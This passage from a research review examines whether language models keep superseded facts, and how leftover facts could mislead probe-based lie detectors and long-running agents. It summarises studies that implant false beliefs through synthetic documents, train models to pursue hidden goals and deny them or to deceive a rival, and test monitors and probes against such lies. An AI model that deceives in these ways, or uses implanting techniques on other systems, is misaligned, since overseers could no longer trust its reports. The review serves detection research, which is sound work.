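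To show that an edit had removed a fact, researchers would need to compare the edited model with one trained from the start on data without that fact. If hidden states, rephrased questions and changes to the weights revealed the old answer no more often in the edited model than in the other, researchers would have good reason to think the fact was gone. The same comparison would provide the missing baseline for the 20-candidate lists. Training a second large model is expensive, but a small model and a set of invented facts would be enough for a first test.

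## Does further training replace old facts or add to them?

In the experiments so far, further training often makes old facts hard to retrieve long before it destroys them, even though it usually changes far more of a model's weights than an edit with ROME or MEMIT. How much stays available depends on the new training text and the order in which the model sees it. However, most of these experiments taught a model additional facts, and few tracked a single fact as its value changed repeatedly.

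### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They trained the model on each fact with LoRA, which learns a compact change to the weights, and merged that change into the model before starting on the next fact. In one condition, the training text repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it consisted of 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

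After the researchers taught the model twenty facts in sequence, it correctly answered 1% of new questions about the first nineteen if all the training used repeated statements, and 46% if it used varied examples. The difference came almost entirely from how they taught the later facts. In a separate experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten others. Regardless of how they taught the first fact, accuracy on it was about 46% when the later training used varied examples and 8% when it used repeated statements.

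The researchers then checked whether anything remained of the facts that the model could no longer use. For each fact, they tracked the log-probability of one sentence that states it, and expressed the result as a share of what the model had originally gained:

$$s = \frac{\log P_{\text{final}} - \log P_{\text{original}}}{\log P_{\text{learned}} - \log P_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{original}}$ is the sentence's probability before any training, $P_{\text{learned}}$ its probability just after the model learned the fact, and $P_{\text{final}}$ its probability after all twenty. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, and the median $s$ in these cases was 0.69.

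Keeping 69% of a gain in log-probability can still mean a large drop in probability. If training raised a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −5 nats, keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at about −16. The sentence would then be about 50,000 times less likely than when the model had just learned it, though still billions of times more likely than before training.

The model's wrong answers suggest that newer facts interfered with its recall of older ones. Of 327 wrong answers in the 54 cases, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact the model had learned later. The paper's main text describes that content as coming from the newest fact, but the fuller account in the appendix includes any later fact.

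These figures come from only about nineteen distinct facts, each trained in three runs. Varied examples produced three complete failures, too few for a comparison. Training on a series of odd statements might also make every odd statement more likely, so it would help to know how the log-probability changed for similar sentences the model never saw. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the lost facts are recoverable.

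### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a fact can survive after the model stops recalling it. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, and then only on new people whose answers overlapped with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The model was never trained on group A again, so the recovery must have come from information that had survived the collapse.

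They explain this with a simplified memory, in which the key for each fact has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all keys, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When the model learns a new fact, the weight change affects every key in proportion to that key's overlap with the new one. For unrelated facts, the overlap is about $\alpha$. Learning many new facts therefore pushes all the old hidden states in the same direction, towards the kinds of answers that the new facts have. The old hidden states still differ from one another, but the model no longer gives the old answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to hurt its predictions for them too, and training partly reverses the shift.

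Subtracting this shift from the transformer's hidden states eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts. Similarly, removing the strongest components of an edited matrix reversed ROME edits. A shared shift might also explain why the model in the twenty-fact experiment produced content from later facts, but no one has tested this.

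The explanation gives less reason to expect an old fact to survive when new text changes it. If the new text gives an existing person a new employer, the old and new facts have the same key, so their overlap is 1 instead of $\alpha$. Training then acts directly on the part of the key that had protected the old fact.

### One person, many employers

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) studied facts that change over time. They generated records dated from 2000 to 2024 for 25,000 invented people, whose birthplaces stayed fixed and whose employers changed fairly often. They trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records in random order.

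The order of the training data largely determined whether new values replaced old ones in the models' answers. Models trained on data in chronological order answered well about the most recent period but poorly about earlier years, even when the question named the year. Models trained on shuffled data answered well about all periods.

Their explanation is that a model learns to use the year only if the year helps it predict the value. The most that the year can reduce the average loss is the conditional mutual information

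$$\mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I)$$

where $V$ is the value, $Y$ is the year, and $I$ identifies the person and the attribute. In a short stretch of chronological training, a person's employer rarely changes, so this quantity is close to zero and the model can ignore the year. In shuffled training, several employers of the same person appear close together, and only the year tells them apart.

Developers usually shuffle the text for a model's initial training, but further training on newer text happens in chronological order. We might therefore expect initial training to preserve a fact's past values and later updates to favour the latest one. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which trains small models over successive generations, reports that fresh data overwrite old values in place. Neither the expectation nor the finding shows that the old values are gone, since a model that answers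 wrongly about 2005 could still store the right value but fail to retrieve it.

The models that had learned in chronological order also needed 27 to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. Zhao and Zhu counted a fact as updated once the new value became more likely than the old one. By that standard, an update can succeed when the model gives the new employer a probability of 41% and the old one 40%. Their conclusions about speed also held under stricter standards, but passing such a test isn't evidence that the model has dropped the old value.

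### Implanting a false fact

Training on a large and varied set of documents can change what a model appears to believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 documents that all presuppose a false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the mixture. Because the model had already learned the usual temperature, this training is an update to an existing fact, although the new value is false.

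They judged how deeply the model believed a fact by its generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, they gave the model tasks where the fact matters indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the implanted fact, or had another model argue against the fact. To test internal representation, they used truth probes to compare implanted facts with ordinary knowledge.

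Most implanted facts passed the behavioural tests. The model used them in indirectly related tasks and usually defended them in debate. When facts were only stated in a system prompt, the model also used them in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Edits made with AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test.

The exceptions were mainly facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had evidently retained the correct law, and the form of the question influenced which law it used.

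A model can also retain an old value without giving it as its answer. In one example, Qwen3-32B's reasoning described 350 °F as common advice for baking cakes, but the model still settled on 450 °F. This suggests that the original fact persisted, unless the synthetic documents mentioned 350 °F.

A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted false facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. It gave similar results when the false facts came from a system prompt, even though the model abandoned those facts under pressure. A reversal in the probe's classifications therefore doesn't establish that the model believes the new fact deeply.

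They also tried a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 ordinary ones, and trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false implants but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

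Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't imply disbelief. For instance, their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could pick up traces of that style. Including true implants reduces this problem, because a probe that flagged everything synthetic would misclassify them.

### Can a model tell which version came last?

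If a model stored some indication of when it learned each fact, it could use this to prefer the newer of two versions. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a signal of this general kind. They trained Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each with questions and answers about different people identified only by random strings. When they later asked the model about these people, its average hidden states for the six stages lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished people from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data.

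Training the model again on an earlier stage moved that stage to the recent end of the line. A further 30 passes through all the stages mixed together weakened the signal, but the probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the size of the hidden states or in the model's confidence didn't fully explain the signal.

The signal would help with an update only if it distinguished the old value of a fact from the new one, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In another experiment, every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely. The stronger signal seems to reflect when a person last appeared in training, which does not distinguish that person's old employer from the new one.

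The amount of training also affects the signal. Giving one stage 15 passes instead of five made it look more recent. An old fact that appears in thousands of documents might therefore look newer than a correction that appears in a few.

The model can at least learn to report the order. After the researchers trained it to say which of two training stages a person appeared in, it was right 79.8% of the time on new people. They didn't show that it uses this information without such training, and they left conflicting facts to future work. A direct test would train the model on one employer and then another for the same people, shift its hidden states along the training-order direction, and check whether its answer changes from the second employer to the first. The model could prefer the new value without any such signal, though, because the latest training may simply have made that value more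 likely.

### Facts that changed after training ended

A deployed model also holds facts that have gone out of date since its cutoff, the date its training data ends. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether hidden states indicate which facts are outdated. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They counted a fact as drifted if the holder of the role at the model's cutoff differed from the holder in April 2026.

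They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the start of the model's answer and measured its success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is the probe's score, this equals

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left(s_{\text{drifted}} > s_{\text{unchanged}}\right)$$

for one drifted and one unchanged case chosen at random, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.93 across six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Methods that look for uncertainty or incorrect answers averaged 0.49 to 0.56.

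The probe must be detecting something that makes a change likely, rather than the change itself. Apart from advance announcements and errors in the stated cutoff, the training data contain no information about who took office later.

One possibility is that it reads only how often a fact changes. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that uses just the number of changes per year before the cutoff, $\rho$, and the time since the cutoff, $t$:

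$$1 - e^{-\rho t}$$

On facts that had changed at least once before, the formula's AUROC was 0.709 and the probe's was 0.905. On facts that had never changed before, where the formula can do no better than chance, the probe scored 0.777. When the researchers trained the probe on 17 kinds of fact and tested it on an eighteenth, it averaged 0.821, so it doesn't just memorise which kinds of fact can change.

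The probe therefore uses more than the past rate of change. It may also use how long the current holder has been in office, or whether an election is due. This would fit its better performance on facts that often appear alongside dates in a large public collection of training text.

Another test gave identical questions to two models with different cutoffs. For facts that changed between those cutoffs, the older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, so the score can't depend only on the wording of the question. But each probe was trained on labels for its own model's cutoff, so the two learned to predict different things. A more informative test would train a probe on the newer model's hidden states to predict the older model's labels. If that worked equally well, the signal would have little to do with which changes were missing from each model's training data.

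A second probe separated two kinds of wrong answer about drifted facts: names of people who had left the post before the model's cutoff, and names that matched no recorded holder. Its mean AUROC was 0.96, but the test sets were small, since Qwen2.5-7B produced only 18 answers of the first kind in the whole dataset. The probe might also be detecting how much the model learned about the organisation, because a model that invents a name probably learned little about it.

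Models sometimes give a name that was already out of date before their training cutoff, which is evidence that old values persist through ordinary training. Llama-2-7B, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain, although he had left before then. Among the six models' outdated answers about drifted facts, 454 named someone who had left before the cutoff and 396 named the person in office at the cutoff.

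Whether the drift signal influences answers is unknown. The researchers removed a different direction, the average difference between outdated and correct answers. Removing it changed none of Llama-2's 300 tested answers and fewer than 10% in the other models with reported results. Adding the direction made the outdated name less likely, so the direction can affect the output, but the models seem to depend on it very little.

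### Correcting an outdated fact in the prompt

Many systems deal with outdated weights by adding a recent document to the prompt. The old value is then in the weights and the new one in the prompt, unlike conflicts where both values are in the prompt. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) built a benchmark from 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number of stable ones, such as birthplaces. They gave models a short passage containing either a true update or a false claim about a stable fact, and asked them to judge whether to rely on the passage.

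| Model | Gave the new answer after a true update | Kept its earlier answer after a true update | Accepted a false claim about a stable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 6.3% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 8.5% | 94.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5% | 5.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 9.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 10.1% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 19.1% | 57.8% |

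With the passage in the prompt, the models seldom gave the answer stored in their weights. But they adopted a false birthplace about as often as a real transfer to a new team. Their success with true updates therefore looks more like a general tendency to follow the prompt than a sign of detecting that the old fact was out of date.

Asking the models to consider whether the fact could change had uneven effects. With GPT-OSS-120B, this consideration appeared in about 61% of the written reasoning for true updates, up from 20%, and correct answers rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. The model accepted false claims about stable facts almost as often as before (57.5%, compared with 57.8%). GPT-OSS-20B gave 20 percentage points more correct answers after true updates but also accepted slightly more false claims, so the instruction may have worked partly by making it more likely to follow the passage.

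Researchers have also disagreed about whether changeable facts are easier to update this way. In 2024, DynamicQA found them harder to update than stable facts, and MuLan found them easier. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results and then applied each study's measure to the other's data. DynamicQA measures how far a passage shifts the distribution of the model's answers, while MuLan counts how often the model adopts the new answer. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

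| Data | Measure | Stable facts | Changeable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | Shift in answers | 6.86 | 6.61 |
| MuLan | Shift in answers | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| DynamicQA | New answer adopted | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MuLan | New answer adopted | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, the direction of the result depends on the data, not the measure. DynamicQA has the less convincing data of the two because it counts a fact as changeable if editors had altered it on Wikipedia. Of its 2,495 changeable facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, one more than the stable facts, and some concern things that don't change, such as who directed a film. Many of those edits were probably corrections.

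MuLan classifies facts by the kind of relation, which is more sensible, but its prompts begin with "Imagine that". A model may answer with an imaginary employer without revising anything it represents as true. The result also varied with model size when Dey and colleagues ran MuLan's test on three Gemma 3 models. Only the 4B model adopted new answers more often for changeable facts than for facts with a single fixed answer (47.4% against 37.7%). In the 1B and 12B models, the two rates were less than one percentage point apart.

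## What do leftover facts mean for lie detection?

Most researchers say that a language model lies when it states something it takes to be false, so checking whether an answer is true isn't enough to tell whether it is a lie. If a model wrongly says that Ana's key is in the drawer, it is lying only if it took the key to be somewhere else. Many lie detectors look for what the model took to be true in its hidden states, which may also contain leftover facts.

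### How an old value could mislead a detector

The simplest detector uses a truth probe. A researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France", and trains a linear probe to classify each statement using the hidden state at its end. The detector then applies the probe at the end of each statement the model makes. A low score suggests that the model represents the statement as false, and the detector reports a lie. Other detectors use a classifier trained on honest and dishonest answers, or ask the model "Did you lie?" and apply a classifier to its reply.

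If the probe still responds to the drawer as the key's location after the key has moved to the jar, the detector will flag an honest answer of "the jar" as a lie. It will also miss the lie when the model answers "the drawer" to mislead someone. A probe that follows the current value avoids both errors, but if the model answers "the drawer" by mistake while its hidden states still encode the jar, the detector will report that mistake as a lie.

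It is hard to know whether a probe tracks the truth or the answer the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and it deceived the rival on every test trial. On those trials, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair of true and false bits the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, but a shortage of data would not normally reverse a probe's ranking.

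Updates create the same ambiguity. If a story puts a key in a drawer and nothing moves, the drawer is the container that the text mentions, the first location it gives for the key, and the key's current location. A probe trained on such stories could be tracking any of these. Stories in which Ana moves the key from the drawer to a jar can distinguish them, by testing how well the probe ranks "The key is in the jar" above "The key is in the drawer". A probe that tracks the current location would have an AUROC of 1, one that tracks the first location would score 0, and one that tracks mentions would score about 0.5, since the text mentions both containers.

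Good results on unchanged facts don't distinguish these probes. Jayabahu compared two probes that, for one version of a prompt, both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. When both were tested on the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### How truth probes respond to context

A probe can track an updated fact only if its output depends on the earlier text. Truth probes respond to context, but not always in the way lie detection requires.

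Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B with yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They read the hidden state at the answer, "Yes" or "No", and calculated a margin:

$$M = \sum_i \left[\varphi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\varphi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

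The margin became negative after the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The probe might have learned only which answer the situation called for, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples labelled according to the real facts. They then replayed two prewritten conversations to the model. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

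In both conversations, the retrained probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions and reversed for questions about the topic. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change.

These reversals seem to come from role-play. When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. It changed much less after the model had told a science-fiction story, where the pretence is explicit. No fact changed in any of these texts, so the probe should not have reversed. In Ana's story, the probe should reverse when she moves the key, because the right answer changes from "the drawer" to "the jar". The experiments show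 that a probe can reverse within a conversation, but they don't show whether it does so when a fact changes.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a supplied passage changes what they call the truth vector. They instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. The truth vector $v$ is the hidden state before the true response minus the hidden state before the false one. Two quantities compare the vector with the passage ($v_c$) to the vector without it ($v_n$):

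$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_n\rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert v_c\rVert}{\lVert v_n\rVert}$$

If a probe's direction matches $v_n$, adding the passage multiplies the gap between its true and false scores by $r\cos\theta$. For example, if the vector becomes 20% longer but turns by 60 degrees, the gap shrinks to 60% of its original size. If the vector turns by more than 90 degrees, the gap reverses and the probe scores false statements higher than true ones.

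The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and most similar in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did, while agreeing passages turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more. The vector's length in the last layer mostly changed little, but in Llama it grew by 20% with contradicting passages and 34% with agreeing ones.

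A contradicting passage resembles an update because the model has one answer in its weights and another in the prompt, but the passage doesn't report that a fact has changed. The measurements are also less specific to truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. A statement's truth determines only whether the supporting or the refuting response counts as true. Giving the statement the opposite label would reverse both $v_c$ and $v_n$ but leave $\theta$ and $r$ unchanged. So $\theta$ and $r$ describe how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of which is correct.

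*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested how premises placed before a statement affect probe scores. Probes in four models responded to supporting and contradicting premises, but irrelevant text also changed their scores considerably. When a premise's hidden states were shifted along the probe's direction, the score of a related statement partly followed. This suggests one way an old fact could mislead a lie detector. The model processes "The key is in the drawer" before anything contradicts it, so the hidden states for that sentence may continue to make later statements about the drawer look true. Nobody has tested whether Ana's move cancels this effect.

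Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple facts, such as which class an animal belongs to, and tested them on answers to questions about a supplied passage and on summaries of articles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes could distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones in both tasks. In a separate test without passages, placing wrongly answered example questions before the real one made almost no difference. The probes' output seemed to depend on the final answer, with little influence from the earlier ones. A lie detector would need to be similarly insensitive to old values.

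However, many of the questions about passages concerned real facts, so the model may have known the answers without the passage. The summaries are a better test, because whether a summary is correct depends on the article. None of these tests was designed to include a fact that changes partway through. The main evidence about truth probes after a real update comes from further training, where the probes usually classified the new version of a fact as true and the old one as false.

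### How detector studies define belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers that are definitely lies, so they must first establish what the model believes. The method they use also determines how they would classify an old-value error.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a claim: the text contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call; the model affirms it once any pressure to deny it is gone; or the model's training required it to learn the claim as true. They trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labeled mainly from evidence in the text or common knowledge. The most elaborate probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last user message and the model's reply.

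Their best probe detected steps towards a hidden goal in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for AI agents, with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the transcript of the agent's actions. The probes also detected lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript. These lies came from eight models that other training had taught to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and the probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models. But asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the transformer probe.

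Attributing beliefs to a model based on evidence in the text is awkward when a fact changes. The story about Ana's key gives clear evidence that the key is in the drawer, then clear evidence that it is in the jar. A rule that ignored the order would attribute both beliefs to the model, so either answer would contradict one of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues address some cases of this kind in FIBS, which includes transcripts of *Among Us*, a game in which players move between rooms and may lie about where they were. Some of the AI judges that check the labels are instructed to reconstruct a player's movements before assessing such a claim.

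Changed facts can also appear in the tool-use transcripts, where an assistant has notes from an earlier session and calls a tool for the latest information. In one, the notes list a software task as blocked, and the tool fails to respond. The honest answer gives the old status with its date and says the tool failed. But changed facts appear in FIBS only incidentally, and the reported results don't compare old values with current ones.

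Assuming that a model believes whatever the text clearly states would also label honest mistakes as lies. If the text clearly says that a key has been moved from the drawer to the jar, and the model mistakenly answers "the drawer", this rule implies that the model believed the key was in the jar and knowingly said something false. The rule is reasonable for a capable model and a short text, where such mistakes are rare. In long texts with many updates, a detector trained on these labels could learn to report ordinary mistakes as lies.

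In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for belief in the model's reasoning and behaviour. They found little evidence that existing models trained to lie held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so they trained 13 reasoning models with hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They kept only answers in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief, and they also tested some of the models on new tasks. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires a choice of gender. Models built on Qwen 3.5 made the assumption they were trained to make in 60% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

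Detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers identified correctly. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
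| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The thresholds for reporting a lie caused some of the decline, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of their eight models from this study, and their probes did better on most of them. Their larger training set may be one reason. They also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning and honest denials that it didn't flag, which would have removed some doubtful cases.

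The hidden behaviours that Cooney and colleagues studied don't change during a conversation. Their prompted lies were about trivia, and they used only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure to lie. This is a sensible way to ensure that wrong answers are lies, but it excludes cases in which the model would give an outdated answer without lying.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie relative to the model's default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, comparing the ordinary assistant with 15 personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate these responses by recognising the persona prompt, so the researchers also inserted both the true and the false answers after that prompt.

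In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. For example, a user might ask for a sum in square brackets, and the model would have to choose between the correct sum in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Persona answers, different prompts | Persona answers, same prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
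|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The researchers built the last probe themselves and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its results on the personas are good evidence that the design helped. The third probe's training data is closest to the case of an updated fact, because the truth of each answer depends on information in the prompt. That probe did well on the personas, but it almost always scored the false answer that followed the instruction higher than the true one.

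Some of the personas hold theories that science has abandoned, like the astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. In such cases, people's beliefs changed while the fact stayed the same. Each conversation also had only one question and answer, and the researchers discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong.

None of these studies reports how well its detectors work on facts that changed, and no published study appears to test a lie detector directly on superseded facts.

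### Telling a mistake from a lie

When the text states a fact, a monitor can discover that "the drawer" is wrong by reading the story, without access to the hidden states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about a system that only looks up stored responses. Such a system's internal states would contain no pattern for a probe to detect, but anyone who knew the right answer could still catch its false statements. A probe could add evidence about whether the model knew its answer was wrong.

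*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) observes that earlier benchmarks often confused lying with a lack of knowledge. In *Rift* (2026), lies that Phi-3-mini was instructed to tell could be separated perfectly from hallucinations, which are answers a model makes up when it lacks the information. Errors in which a model gives an outdated fact are likely to be harder to tell from lies, because when Guo and colleagues' models gave an old preference, a probe could usually still read the current one.

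Probing a model's hidden states for the current value could help an engineer tell a mistake from ignorance. If the model answers "the drawer" while a probe recovers the current value, "jar", the model had the information available when it answered but failed to use it, so a reminder might be enough to correct it. But a lie would produce the same mismatch between the hidden states and the answer, so a detector that relies on this mismatch couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. The engineer would need further evidence that the model chose the wrong answer deliberately.

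A follow-up question doesn't necessarily show whether the model knew its answer was false. When the user asks "Did you lie?", the model can search the story again and may now find the jar. A probe on its reply could then indicate that the first answer was false, even if nothing in the model marked it as false at the time. Written reasoning may be more informative, but only if the model writes down its real reasons. If the model overlooks Ana's move in its reasoning, that suggests a mistake. If it mentions the jar and then decides to say "the drawer", that suggests a lie.

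Some probes may also classify old-value errors as true because they track likelihood rather than truth. When von Klinski and colleagues gave a model examples that made the false answer more likely than the true one, one probe's AUROC fell to 0.399. A probe that tracks likelihood would tend to classify an old-value error as true, because the model gives that answer only when it is the most likely one. It would also classify a lie as true if the prompt had made the lie the most likely answer.

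### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would use stories in which a fact is updated, and collect honest and dishonest answers that give the old value, the current value or an unrelated one. The table shows what an ideal probe for the old value and one for the current value would do in each case.

| Answer | How it arises | Old-value probe | Current-value probe | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
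| The jar | Correct and honest | Reports a lie | Accepts | No |
| The jar | The model believes "drawer" and tries to mislead | Reports a lie | Accepts | Yes |
| The drawer | Honest old-value error | Accepts | Reports a lie | No |
| The drawer | The model believes "jar" and repeats the old fact | Accepts | Reports a lie | Yes |
| The cupboard | Honest mistake | Reports a lie | Reports a lie | No |
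| The cupboard | Invented to mislead | Reports a lie | Reports a lie | Yes |

Each probe gives the same result for the honest and the dishonest version of every answer, so neither is a true lie detector, even if it reads its value perfectly. In the second row, the model says something true while trying to deceive, which Hollinsworth and colleagues would count as a knowing falsehood because their definition depends on what the model believes.

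To establish what the model believes, researchers could ask it each question several times with no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues did this five times per question, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did it ten times in one of their tests. Unlike these two groups, the researchers should keep the stories in which the model consistently gives the old location, because these are the honest errors. Smaller models would make many such errors if the key moved many times.

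The most informative comparison is between the two rows in which the answer is "the drawer", because both contain the same false statement. The researchers could insert this answer after the same prompt in stories where the model believes "drawer" and in stories where it believes "jar", so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising an instruction to lie. The two groups should have similar lengths and numbers of updates, or the probe might detect difficult stories instead of lies. The researchers should also test lies that the model produced itself, since it may process inserted answers differently.

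The test should also compare probes at different positions. A probe on the original statement, "The key is in the drawer", can't reflect Ana's later move, so a detector that relied on it would raise a false alarm whenever the model honestly answered "the jar". Probing the answer is more promising, since the values in Dokme and Heck's dialogues became much easier to read once the text had named the detail in question. Finding "drawer" there would still not be enough to show a lie, because models may store values without marking whose belief they are, and "drawer" could be where Ben thinks the key is.

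Researchers should train one probe on simple facts, another on stories without changes, and a third on stories with changes. If only the third follows the current location, better training data might solve much of the problem. They should then keep each probe fixed throughout the test. When Jayabahu retrained a probe for each of 14 versions of a prompt, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single fixed probe scored at least 0.875 on every version.

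Some updates should not name the new location, as in "Ana puts the key with the coin". Otherwise, a probe could succeed by reading a copy of the word "jar". Jayabahu raises a similar concern about the secret bit.

A modest rise in the false alarm rate could make a lie detector's reports much less reliable. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, and that a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. It raises 99 false alarms, so nearly half of its reports are correct. If a fifth of the honest answers concern changed facts, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of those and still 1% of the rest, it raises about 277 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its reports are correct.

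## What do leftover facts mean for agents that work over long histories?

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, for instance by reading files, searching the web or making bookings. The program usually adds each result to a log that the model reads before the next step. If a coding agent opens a settings file, changes it and opens it again, the log contains both versions. The same happens when a price changes during a search or a user revises a plan. The agent's earlier output, such as a budget based on the old price, also stays in the log.

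Recent models should have little trouble with a single clear update, since several already act correctly when a user explicitly revises a request. But in long logs, the same fact often changes many times and its old value often comes up again later, and both make models more likely to use the old value by mistake. People also often mention a change without saying which earlier facts it makes out of date.

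### Knowing about a change and acting on it

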